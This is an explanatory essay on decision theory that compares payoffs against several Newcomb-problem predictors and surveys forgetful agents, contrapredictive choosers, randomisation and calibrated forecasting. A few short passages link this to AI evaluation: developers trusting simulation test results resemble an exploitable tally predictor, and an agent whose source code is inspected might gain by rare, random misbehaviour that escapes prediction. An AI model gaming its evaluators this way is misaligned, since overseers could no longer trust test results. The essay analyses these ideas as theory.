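In the third step, a player that has just decided to change strategy should give a low probability to any equivalence that pairs its present choice with the same choice in earlier games. In the fourth step, it will then usually fall back on CDT towards its past selves, though it may still adopt a rule because of its equivalence with a simulation. The author doesn't regard falling back on CDT as a failure, and expects agents with different abilities to find equivalences to decide differently in the same situation.

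Pragmatic FDT therefore lets a learner act without settling which function it is "really" running. The author concedes that a predictor could still defeat it, for instance by rewarding an agent for choosing its second-best option.

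## Four predictors and a changing strategy: where the definitions disagree

A player that responds to its history can count as one procedure receiving new inputs or as a procedure that keeps changing. If it matters which description is right, the difference should show up in what the player earns or in what it ought to do. Four predictors with simple rules are enough to check this:

- The simulator runs a perfect copy of the player's program, with all the player's memories, and forecasts whatever the copy does.
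- The copier forecasts that the player will repeat its previous choice.
- The tally predictor, which is Heighn's Omega, forecasts one-boxing if the player took one box in more than half of the earlier games.
- The eye-colour predictor forecasts one-boxing for brown-eyed players and two-boxing for blue-eyed ones.

The boxes hold the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. The copier and the tally predictor have no past choices to use before the first game, so suppose they fill the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories by the average utility an agent would get if it faced a dilemma repeatedly. The average payoff is a useful measure here too, although with the copier and the tally predictor each game affects later ones.

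### What alternating earns

If a player takes one box in odd-numbered games and both in even-numbered ones, the simulator forecasts every choice correctly. The player collects $1,000,000 in each odd game and $1,000 in each even game, an average of $500,500 per game.

The copier is wrong in every game after the first. In even games it predicts one-boxing, and the player takes both boxes for $1,001,000. In odd games it predicts two-boxing, and the player opens a single empty box. The long-run average is again $500,500.

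The averages match because, against either predictor, each one-boxing brings in $1,000,000 and each two-boxing brings in $1,000. When the player takes one box, the million dollars is in that game's box if the predictor is the simulator and in the next game's box if it is the copier. For any series of choices, the two totals differ by at most $1,000,000, because only the first and last games can make a difference. So a player gains nothing in the long run from facing the copier instead of the simulator, even if the copier gets every choice wrong. This result and the averages below follow from the predictors' rules by arithmetic and do not come from a published source.

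With the tally predictor, the order of the choices matters as well as their number. After every even-numbered game, the alternating player has taken one box exactly half the time, which is not enough for the predictor to fill the box. The player therefore finds the box empty in odd games and full in even ones, as with the copier, and averages $500,500.

The player could instead take one box twice and then alternate, taking both boxes in games 3, 5, 7 and so on. Its share of one-boxing would never fall to half, so it would find a full box every time and its average winnings would approach $1,000,500. Heighn gives this figure for an FDT agent that knows the tally rule, and credits the idea to a conversation with Soares. No player can do better in the long run, because keeping the boxes full requires one-boxing in more than half of the games, and an empty box costs the player far more than it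 gains by taking both boxes one more time.

A player that alternates but starts by taking both boxes averages only $500 per game after the first. Its share of one-boxing never rises above half, so every opaque box after the first game is empty. In the long run, all three players take one box half the time.

| Player's choices | Simulator | Copier | Tally predictor | Eye colour, blue eyes | Eye colour, brown eyes |
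|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One, both, one, both... | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500 | $1,000,500 |
| Both, one, both, one... | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500 | $500 | $1,000,500 |
| One, one, both, one, both... | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000,500 | $500 | $1,000,500 |

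### Wrong forecasts and profits

The eye-colour predictor shows most clearly that a player can make forecasts wrong without profiting from it. A blue-eyed player who always takes one box makes every forecast wrong and earns nothing. A brown-eyed player who always takes both boxes also makes every forecast wrong, but earns $1,001,000 a game, the most anyone can get.

The tally predictor does worst against the player that alternates, since every forecast after the first is wrong. A player that one-boxes in the first two rounds and then alternates earns about twice as much, even though the predictor gets half of its choices right.

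Always taking one box earns $1,000,000 a game from the simulator, the copier and the tally predictor. A changing strategy does better in the long run only against the tally predictor, and by at most $500 a game. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* advises taking one box when the game repeats indefinitely. That advice is therefore right for the simulator and the copier, and slightly too cautious for the tally predictor.

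A contributor to LessWrong reached similar advice by "unrolling" the single game into a repeated one. Omega predicts that the player will repeat their previous choice, and the player picks either a program that always takes one box or one that always takes both. The one-box program earns more. The contributor allows only these two programs so that a past choice can stand in for the present one, which it couldn't do if the program alternated. Allowing an alternating program wouldn't change the advice, since it earns an average of only $500,500 per round, but Omega would no longer be an accurate predictor.

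These payoffs are the same whether we describe the alternating player as one procedure that takes the game number as an input or as two procedures taking turns. The copier and the tally predictor use only the player's choices, and the simulator copies whatever produces those choices, including the player's knowledge of which game it is playing.

### The last game, with a memory of the others

The description could still affect what the player ought to do. Suppose the player has taken one box in 100 games, remembers them all, and knows both the predictor's rule and that game 101 is the last. Its choice in that game can't affect any later prediction.

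An FDT agent considers N(h101), the output of its decision function given the history before game 101. The tally predictor's record consists of the outputs N(h1) to N(h100), which the function gave on other inputs. If no arrow in the agent's model leads from N(h101) to those earlier outputs, then imagining a different choice now leaves the record as it is and the box full:

value of two-boxing = 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $1,001,000

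value of one-boxing = $1,000,000

So FDT recommends taking both boxes. The same reasoning applies to the copier, whose forecast comes from N(h100) alone. This derivation applies Yudkowsky and Soares's formula to Heighn's example, but neither they nor Heighn present it.

Strictly, the formula doesn't let the agent assume it has reached game 101 with this record. The agent must also count the possibility that it never would have, in which case N(h101) doesn't affect what it does. If s is the probability of reaching game 101 with this record, two-boxing is better by s × $1,000, which is less than $1,000 but still positive.

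Yudkowsky and Soares get a result of the same form for the smoking lesion. In their model the lesion affects how much the agent likes smoking, so the agent can't tell which of two decision functions it is running. An agent with the lesion sets the output of the function associated with liking smoking and keeps its existing probabilities for the output of the other. Smoking is then better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability of having the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, but their calculation shows how they apply the formula when a function might run on different inputs.

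They treat the transparent version of Newcomb's problem the same way. The agent sets what it would do on seeing a full box without changing its probability of taking both boxes on seeing an empty one. If changing one output had to change the other, their calculation would give a different result.

### How sure the player has to be

Their example of the person who keeps going to the gym suggests the opposite. In it, deciding to skip today means expecting to skip next week too, even though the history will be slightly different by then. An FDT agent therefore needs to know whether game 101 resembles the first 100 closely enough for its outputs to change together.

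Let c be the agent's probability that they do, so that imagining two-boxing now means imagining two-boxing in all the earlier games too. The value of taking both boxes is then

c × 1,000 + (1 − c) × 1,001,000

One-boxing is still worth $1,000,000, so it is better when

c × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means c > 0.001

The agent should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.9% sure that its present output could differ from the earlier ones. That much confidence is hard to justify, because there is no general method for finding dependencies between its present and earlier outputs.

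Remembering that it took one box 100 times isn't enough to give the agent this confidence, since an FDT agent facing transparent boxes doesn't treat even a million it can see as settled. In the transparent-box case, however, the predictor has forecast the output the agent is now choosing, while the record of past games doesn't include game 101.

A better reason for confidence is that taking one box helped to fill later boxes in every game except the last, game 101. A player that takes one box while doing so helps to fill later boxes, and both when it doesn't, is following the same reasoning throughout. The gym-goer has no comparable reason to treat today differently from next week. For a player that understands the tally rule, c should therefore be very small, and two-boxing seems to be the right choice. If the player had taken one box for 100 games out of habit, without considering later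 games, a connection would be harder to rule out.

An FDT agent that had planned all 101 games in advance wouldn't have built such a long record of taking one box anyway. Taking one box in the first 100 games and both in the last earns $101,001,000. Taking one box twice and then alternating, starting with both boxes, earns $101,050,000, because the agent takes both boxes 50 times and the opaque box is never empty.

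### Why the description makes no difference here

FDT's recommendation for game 101 changes to one-boxing when the predictor is the simulator, even though the record is the same as before. The simulator runs the player's program on the full history, so its forecast depends on N(h101) itself. If the agent imagines taking both boxes, it also has to imagine an empty box and a payoff of $1,000, whereas one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

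Suppose the history changes the player's procedure instead of being an input to it. The player in game 101 then runs a new function, while the tally records what older functions did. Changing the new function's output doesn't change the tally, so the player should take both boxes with the tally. The simulator copies the current player, so it runs the new function too, and the player should take one box. This is the same advice as when the history is an input.

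For all four predictors, what matters is whether the forecast depends on the player's current choice or only on other things, such as earlier choices or eye colour. The same is true of a predictor that simulates an outdated copy of the player. Suppose it saved the player's program before the first game and always runs that copy as though no games had taken place. The copy takes one box every time, so the predictor always fills the opaque box. The real player can remember the earlier games and take both boxes in every game after the first, winning $1,001,000 each time. One could accurately say that the predictor ran the right function on the wrong input, or that it ran a function the player has since replaced. The player can exploit the mistake under either description.

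Heighn's argument that past and present selves choose together is on firmer ground if the player has no memory.

### The absent-minded driver

A standard example of a forgetful agent in game theory is a driver who has to turn off at the second of two identical intersections but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. Turning off at the first is worth nothing, turning off at the second is worth $4, and driving past both is worth $1.

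The driver can't plan to do different things at the two intersections, because he can't tell them apart. If he continues with probability p at each, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about $1.33. *Absent minded driver dilemma*, an explanatory entry on LessWrong, describes the example as notable because the two decisions are logically correlated even though there is no predictor. The correlation comes entirely from the driver's poor memory.

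The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who introduced the example, thought it led to an inconsistency. Once the driver reaches an intersection, he may already be at the second one, and changing his plan now can't alter the probability of that. Under their analysis, a causal reasoner settles on continuing with probability 4/9, which earns only about $1.19. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ, but that there is no paradox. In their analysis, the driver's decision at one intersection doesn't affect his decision at the other. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, every probability of continuing looks equally good at this one, so he has no reason to abandon the original plan.

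*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definitions. Situations that a player can't distinguish form an "information set", and a strategy assigns one randomised action to each set. A player that can pass through the same set more than once in a game is absent-minded, and it makes a fresh random draw with the same probabilities each time. One example is an AI that developers test in simulation and that must later act in the real world without knowing what it did in the tests. Developers who use the test results to decide how far to trust the AI are in much the same position as the tally predictor.

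### The last game without a memory

Suppose the player forgets each game as soon as it ends and can't tell which of the 101 games it is in. Only game 101 pays, and the first 100 provide the tally predictor's record. The player has the same blank history as input in every game, so it sets only one output, the probability p of taking one box. The dispute about inputs and changes of procedure no longer arises, because the input, the procedure and p are the same in every game.

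The predictor fills the box if X, the number of one-boxings in the first 100 games, is at least 51. Since X follows a binomial distribution, the expected payoff in game 101 is

1,000,000 × P(X ≥ 51) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The copier looks only at game 100, in which the player also took one box with probability p, so with the copier the expected payoff is

1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

Calculating both for several values of p gives these results:

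| p | Chance that the tally predictor fills the box | Payoff with the tally predictor | Payoff with the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.02% | about $460,700 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | 97.29% | about $973,300 | $600,400 |
| 0.7 | 99.998% | about $1,000,280 | $700,300 |
| 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

At p = 0.5 the player does worse with the tally predictor than with the copier, because an exact 50–50 split has an 8% chance of occurring and leaves the box empty. As p rises above one half, a majority soon becomes almost certain. The best value is about 0.71, which also earns about $1,000,280. Above that, the player loses more by leaving the $1,000 behind more often than it gains from a more certain majority.

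At p = 0.71 the tally predictor almost always forecasts one-boxing and is wrong 29% of the time, so even a player without memory can profit from some wrong forecasts. The player would make about $720 more if it knew when it was in game 101, because it could then build a perfect record and be certain to take both boxes at the end.

With the copier, occasional two-boxing never pays, and the best value of p is 1. The same is true of a perfect predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which reads the player's policy and forecasts one-boxing with the same probability p. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

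p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 0.5, the forecast does not depend on p. In the experiment, the opaque box holds $10, and one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. The chance of a full box rises in fixed proportion to increases in p, whereas under the tally predictor's majority rule, even a modest preference for one-boxing makes a full box nearly certain.

### How a causal reasoner can get stuck

A CDT agent without a memory can reason as Aumann and his co-authors do about the driver. It thinks each of the 101 games is equally likely to be the present one. If it is in one of the first 100, taking one box helps only when the other 99 recorded games include exactly 50 one-boxings, so that its choice creates a majority. Let t be the probability of this. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

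(100/101) × t × 1,000,000 − (1/101) × 1,000

This is positive when t is greater than 1 in 100,000. If the agent expects to take one box with a probability between about 0.30 and 0.71 in the other games, the condition holds and it has reason to take one box now. At about 0.71 the advantage disappears, so the agent is indifferent and can settle on the probability that earns the most, just as the driver can settle on 2/3.

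But it can also settle on always taking both boxes. If it expects to take both boxes in every other game, taking one box just this once can't create a majority, so it takes both and earns $1,000. Each decision makes causal sense given the others, but together they cost the agent nearly a million dollars.

Tewolde and colleagues' general framework defines one kind of equilibrium for evidential reasoners and another for causal reasoners. Both are weaker requirements than playing the best overall strategy. The evidential kind requires the best randomised action at each information set, given what the player does at the others. Here there is only one set, so an evidential reasoner has to choose the best overall p, about 0.71. The causal kind also allows p = 0, because a slight increase from zero doesn't improve the payoff. FDT gives the same answer as evidential reasoning, because an FDT agent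 considering a different p imagines using it in all 101 games.

The four predictors reveal a practical disagreement about past choices when the player can't tell the games apart, but not when it learns from them. A player that remembers its record and knows the copier's or tally predictor's rule should take both boxes in the last game under CDT, EDT and FDT.

### A program that hides the real game

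A programmer writing on LessWrong built a predictor that relies on a similar kind of ignorance. It plays several "maybe real" games with a person to learn whether they take one box or both. It then makes a single forecast for the game that counts, without telling the player that this game has begun. The programmer tuned its accuracy to above 90% and argued that, because it made only one forecast, it played Newcomb's problem itself, not a repeated version.

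Another contributor objected that the program makes the box likely to be full for a habitual one-boxer, but not for anyone who happens to take one box in a given game. A habitual one-boxer who learned that the forecast was already fixed could safely take both boxes. The programmer accepted that a player who somehow knew which game was real could beat the program. But a player who doesn't know and takes both boxes even once may have to take one box for a long time before the program classifies the player as a one-boxer again.

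The player in this case remembers everything but doesn't know which game counts. A CDT agent therefore still has a reason to take one box, since the predictor might be using any given game to judge it. But unlike the player with no memory, it can keep count. If the program used the tally rule, the player could take one box twice and then alternate, and the box would be full whichever game turned out to be real.

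### What each definition implies

The definitions disagree about whether the copier's and the tally predictor's forecasts depend on a player that can count games. But whichever definition is right, such a player should take both boxes in the last game with either predictor.

The table assumes that the player knows which predictor it faces and does not randomise when it has a memory. The FDT entries are derived from the formula, with c close to zero. In the last game with a memory, CDT and FDT agents choose differently only against the simulator, where a CDT agent takes both boxes unless it thinks it might be the simulated player. EDT agents make the same choices as FDT agents against all four predictors, because a known record or eye colour screens off the choice.

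| Predictor | Yudkowsky and Soares: history is an input | Yudkowsky and Soares: history changes the procedure | Casper | FDT in game 101, with a memory | FDT in game 101, without a memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Depends on the output for the present game | Depends on the present function | Depends on the player | One box | One box |
| Copier | Depends on the output for game 100 | Depends only on an earlier function | Does not depend on a player that can alternate | Both boxes | One box |
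| Tally predictor | Depends on the outputs for games 1 to 100 | Depends only on earlier functions | Does not depend on a player that can count | Both boxes | One box with probability 0.71 |
| Eye colour | No dependence | No dependence | No dependence | Both boxes | Both boxes |

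## Computing or randomising past a forecast

The players in the previous section changed what they did in response to earlier games. A player could instead try to make the forecast wrong, either by working it out before choosing and doing the opposite, or by flipping a coin to choose. Both methods can work, but they don't always earn the player more.

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

Suppose the predictor is a computer program, P, that always finishes and always answers either "one box" or "both boxes". A programmer can write a player, D, that contains a copy of P and follows these instructions:

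- Run P to find out what it forecasts for D.
- If the forecast is "one box", take both boxes.
- If the forecast is "both boxes", take one box.

P is wrong about D whichever answer it gives. The same construction works against any such program, so no program can forecast every player correctly. Simulating D doesn't help, because the simulated D would run P, which would simulate D again, and P would never finish.

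In a long series of games, a player can make every predictor on a numbered list wrong at least once. It runs predictor 1 in game 1 and does the opposite of the forecast, then does the same with predictor 2 in game 2, and continues down the list. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method of Georg Cantor's. Given a numbered list of endless sequences, Cantor built a new one that differs from the first sequence in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

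D collects $1,001,000 if P wrongly forecasts one-boxing and nothing if P wrongly forecasts two-boxing. Someone who knows that P will face D can therefore set P to forecast two-boxing every time. P is then wrong in every game, and D earns $1,000 a game less than a player who always takes both boxes.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss predictors that reveal their forecasts in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about. If an agent does the opposite of any forecast it hears, the predictor can't tell it an accurate one. If the agent does whatever is forecast, the predictor may be able to control it by choosing which forecast to announce. But the agent can choose whichever pattern of responses serves it best.

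### Scriven's contrapredictive chooser

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some human choices cannot be predicted even in principle. He calls choosers "contrapredictive" if they care more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options. Such choosers also know all the information behind the forecast and can work out what follows from it before the deadline.

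Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser can draw the same conclusion and wants to surprise the predictor, so the chooser takes a different option. This contradicts the assumption, so the information must imply either a false forecast or no forecast.

Scriven thinks duplicating the forecast is better than choosing at random. A random choice among n options still gives the predictor a 1-in-n chance of guessing right, while duplication removes that chance. The chooser can also spoil statistical forecasts. If the predictor expects options from the first half of the list r% of the time, the chooser can take them (100 − r)% of the time. This rule fails when r is 50, because it makes the forecast come true, so the chooser would have to aim for some other percentage.

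Scriven points out that a person choosing among n options can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts. A player with only two ways to take the boxes can prove one predictor wrong, but if two predictors disagree, one of them will be right.

Scriven accepts that a predictor with secret information can succeed. The chooser works out a forecast from the information they think the predictor has, does the opposite, and so does what the better-informed predictor expected. But if the predictor keeps acting on such forecasts, the chooser will probably notice and either correct their estimate of what the predictor knows or start randomising. Scriven therefore advises the predictor to save the secret information for an occasion when the gain is very large.

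He concludes that a predictive device's successful track record can enable a chooser to make it fail. Suppose a mysterious device forecasts someone's choices perfectly during a trial period. At first nobody has reason to trust it, so its readings aren't a basis for rational prediction. Once the trial has shown that it works, the readings become part of the predictor's information, and a contrapredictive chooser with access to them can make the device fail. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, goes further and denies that any evidence could establish a predictor's skill.

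However, Scriven's argument doesn't fit Newcomb's problem very well. The player usually wants money, and would rather confirm a forecast of two-boxing for $1,000 than refute it for nothing. The player also doesn't usually know what information the predictor used.

### Whether both sides can finish calculating

David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor can do enough calculation to finish the forecast. The chooser, whom they call the "avoider", can be sure of spoiling the forecast only if the avoider can do enough calculation to duplicate the predictor's work. But how much each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts lets both finish, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

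A predictor and an avoider might not both have time to finish their calculations. Suppose each has to go through the other's whole calculation and then take one more step. If the avoider can do a million steps, a predictor that can do a million and one will finish, and the avoider won't have time to duplicate the forecast. An avoider that can do a million and two steps will beat that predictor. Both could finish only if each could do more steps than the other, which is impossible.

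Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given avoider, some predictor can forecast what the avoider will do, and that for any given predictor, some avoider can defeat the forecast. Neither claim implies that there is an avoider whom no predictor could forecast, which is what Scriven wanted to show. They see no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise and regard Scriven's argument as a proof that it is false.

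A common reply to Scriven is that the predictor should work out a forecast and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson reject this because the avoider would duplicate the reversal too. The avoider needs only the final version of the forecast, however many times the predictor reverses it.

Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limit on its calculation, which can delay its choice until it has duplicated the forecast or learned that the predictor can't finish. No finite predictor could forecast such an avoider. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either of two unlimited calculators finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

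Their reply makes predictability depend on how much the player can calculate compared with the predictor. Almost any player can calculate enough to escape the copier in the previous section, since its forecast is just the player's last choice. The player can't do this against a simulator that has already run the player's whole deliberation, including any attempt to work out the forecast. Varying the strategy from game to game doesn't help unless it also makes the deliberation too long for the simulator to finish.

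Scriven's conclusion still has defenders. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses a similar paradox of predictability to argue against scientific determinism. Scriven was more cautious, as he thought exact laws might explain every choice afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it.

### When the stronger player loses

Even a player with more computing power than its predictor may end up poorer. This problem is called "agent simulates predictor", after Vladimir Slepnev's 2011 post *Example decision theory problem: "Agent simulates predictor"*. Gary Drescher described a version in which the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail but understands its decision theory and knows its computing power. The agent can simulate the predictor completely and follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a logical decision theory under which an agent does whatever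 its earlier self would have committed it to do.

The agent runs its simulation and learns what the predictor forecast. It now treats the contents of the opaque box as settled, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whether that box is full or empty. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

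*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal model in which the agent and predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger system for set theory that can prove that PA's theorems are true. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

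In the version where the agent wins $1,000,000, the predictor has more computing power than the agent and searches through all the proofs in PA. The agent searches only short proofs, but in ZFC. The agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to a full box, so it takes one box.

In the swapped version, the agent searches all proofs in PA, and the predictor searches only short proofs in ZFC. The agent can work out what the predictor does by running it. It first looks for a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If the opaque box is full, the agent finds this proof and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and no proof of anything better, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove that the agent will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves the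 opaque box empty.

One commenter noted that in this second version the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may be right to take both boxes. They still found it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing would earn it nothing, but can't prove that one-boxing would earn it $1,000,000.

The agent wouldn't do better by choosing the opposite of the forecast. In this model, the predictor leaves the box empty when it finds no proof of what the agent will do. If the agent always did the opposite, any proof about its choice would lead to a forecast that made the proof's conclusion false. A predictor with sound axioms would therefore find no proof and leave the box empty, and the agent would take only that box and get nothing.

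An agent that took one box whatever its simulation showed would do better, as long as the predictor could work this out. An FDT agent facing transparent boxes does something similar, but the agent here has calculated the forecast instead of seeing its result in the boxes. To take one box, it has to treat a calculation it has already finished as still depending on its choice. FDT's formula includes no rule for when an agent should do this.

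Better prediction can be a disadvantage outside Newcomb's problem too. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent gets its own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Agent B can predict A perfectly, and A knows this. A chooses 9. B foresees this, and its best reply is 1. B would have done better if A had known that B would refuse such a small share.

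### Leaving the choice to a coin

A player can also choose by tossing a coin, since a predictor may know everything about the player and still not know how the coin will land. Lewis and Richardson treat this as a separate method from duplicating the forecast. Randomising can make the player at most as unpredictable as the best randomiser available. Scriven notes that dice are predictable in principle, but that a quantum device isn't, on what he considered the best-supported view of quantum theory.

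In a footnote to his original paper on Newcomb's problem, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he foresees that the player will consciously randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. The predictor needs to foresee only the decision to toss the coin, not how it will land. A player who tosses a fair coin then averages $500, half of what plain two-boxing earns.

Without this rule, the result depends on how the predictor uses what it knows about the player's probabilities. It might forecast whichever choice is more likely, leaving the box empty if the chances are equal. Or it might fill the box with a probability equal to the player's probability of taking one box. The table gives the player's average payoff in each case.

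| Predictor's rule | Fair coin | 51% chance of one-boxing | Always one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box empty for anyone who randomises | $500 | $490 | $1,000,000 |
| Forecast the more likely choice | $500 | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 |
| Fill the box with the player's own probability | $500,500 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |

Randomising beats steady one-boxing only when the predictor forecasts the more likely choice. Against such a predictor, a player who uses a coin to one-box 51% of the time is nearly as unpredictable as possible, but earns only $490 more per game on average. Neal's player who faces several unreliable simulations exploits the same weakness.

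*Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. Planning to steal regularly would be a bad strategy, because the interviewer would foresee it. But stealing only as a rare, random deviation might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer may not be able to predict it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing.

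### Trying to dodge Death

Randomising is more valuable when the agent wants the forecast to be wrong, as in Death in Damascus. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1 fare to Aleppo, but a CDT agent has trouble deciding whether to leave.

Suppose the agent values its life at $1,000 and thinks it will stay with probability p. It gives the same probability to Death being in Damascus, and it assumes that its own move can't change where Death is. The causal values are then

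staying: 1,000 × (1 − p)

fleeing: 1,000 × p − 1

If the agent is 90% sure that it will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once it leans towards fleeing, it must conclude that Death is probably in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. On the philosopher James Joyce's account of CDT, the agent keeps revising its beliefs until the two values are equal, which happens when its probability of staying is p = 0.5005. *Cheating Death in Damascus* supposes that the agent then decides by flipping a mental coin with that bias.

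The coin seems random to the agent, but Death can predict it. The agent stays in Damascus slightly more than half the time and always dies. At equilibrium, the agent assigns each option a causal value of $499.50, as if it had about an even chance of surviving, even though it knows that Death is never wrong. Levinstein and Soares also object that the agent sometimes pays $1 to die in Aleppo.

The 2017 version of the paper gives a reason for using a coin with this bias. An agent that often faces such dilemmas, and assigns probability 0.5005 to staying each time, should stay about 50.05% of the time. Otherwise its beliefs about its own behaviour would be inaccurate in a way it could have noticed. Death still finds the agent every time, even if those beliefs match its behaviour perfectly.

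The philosopher Arif Ahmed changed the problem by making fleeing free and adding a truly random coin, which the agent can buy for $1. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin but can't predict how it will land. Buying it gives the agent a 50% chance of surviving, worth $499 after the price, while not buying it means certain death. CDT, on the usual accounts, still recommends against buying, because wherever the agent thinks Death is, at least one of staying and fleeing has a causal value of $500 or more. FDT and EDT both recommend buying the coin.

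Nozick's predictor can leave the box empty if he predicts that the player will toss a coin. Death can't punish randomising in this way, because he has to pick one of two cities, and a fair coin gives the agent an even chance of being in the other.

When no such coin is available, an agent can do better by choosing where Death will find it. Levinstein and Soares add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Climbing it costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500, and surviving there is worth −$1. A CDT agent rejects Olympus because going to either city has a higher causal value, wherever Death is. It goes to one city and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever it goes, so it climbs the mountain and gets $500.

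### Simulating a player who randomises

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and learn the exact action the other will take. In games of trust, this can leave both players better off if the simulator gives up little. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík and colleagues, 2024) studies simulation that reveals only the probabilities of the other player's actions.

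An investor can walk away, leaving both sides with nothing, or trust an agent with some money. If the agent is honest, each gains $20. If it cheats, the investor loses $100 and the agent gains $100. An investor who can foresee the agent's actual choice will refuse whenever the agent is about to cheat, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

Now suppose the investor can see only the probability q that the agent will be honest. Investing is worthwhile if

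20q > 100(1 − q), which means q > 5/6

An agent that is honest just over five-sixths of the time still gets the investment and averages about $33, compared with $20 if it is always honest. The investor's average gain is then close to zero, too little to pay for the simulation. But without a simulation, the agent would do better by always cheating, so the investor would not invest.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the second paper's general finding that simulation no longer helps both players in every game of trust once the simulated player can randomise unpredictably. It can still help if the simulator can adjust how much to trust the other player. If an investor puts in more money the more honest the agent is, the agent has a reason to be more than barely trustworthy. In the same way, a predictor removes the advantage of the 51% coin if it fills the box with a probability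 equal to the player's probability of taking only that box.

### Calibrated forecasts of an unpredictable player

A forecaster can give the probability that the player will take one box, rather than predict a single choice. Such forecasts are "calibrated" if the probabilities match how often the player takes one box. For example, the player should take one box in about 70% of the games for which the forecast was 70%.

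A player that can work out each forecast can keep the forecasts from matching how often it one-boxes. It takes both boxes whenever the forecast gives one-boxing a probability of 50% or more, and one box otherwise. For example, it never one-boxes after a forecast of 70% and always does after a forecast of 30%. This strategy works against any forecaster that does not randomise.

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and remember every earlier game, but must choose without knowing the forecaster's latest random draw.

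In a simple version of the method, the forecaster keeps a separate record for each probability it might announce. A forecast of 0% can't have been too high, and one of 100% can't have been too low, so somewhere between them there must be two neighbouring values, say 49% and 51%, where the lower hasn't been too high so far and the upper hasn't been too low. The forecaster chooses randomly between these two. Whatever the player does, one of the two forecasts would have its record improved if chosen, and the other would have its record worsened if chosen. The forecaster sets the odds so that these effects roughly cancel.

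Suppose the forecaster chooses between a 49% and a 51% chance of one-boxing, with equal odds, in each of 1,000 games, and the player takes one box in 500 of them. The player can't tell which forecast is coming, so they one-box about half the time after each, and both forecasts are off by only about one percentage point. If the player started one-boxing 70% of the time, their choices after each forecast would soon show that both were too low, and the forecaster would raise its forecasts.

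Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues (2016) found a related result in *Logical Induction* for an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or disproved. They treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and require that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

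Some sentences refer to their own prices. One example, for each day n, is "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents." If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and the contract is worth $1; otherwise, the sentence is false and the contract is worth nothing. Every price therefore differs from the contract's actual value by at least 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n increases. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to 80%.

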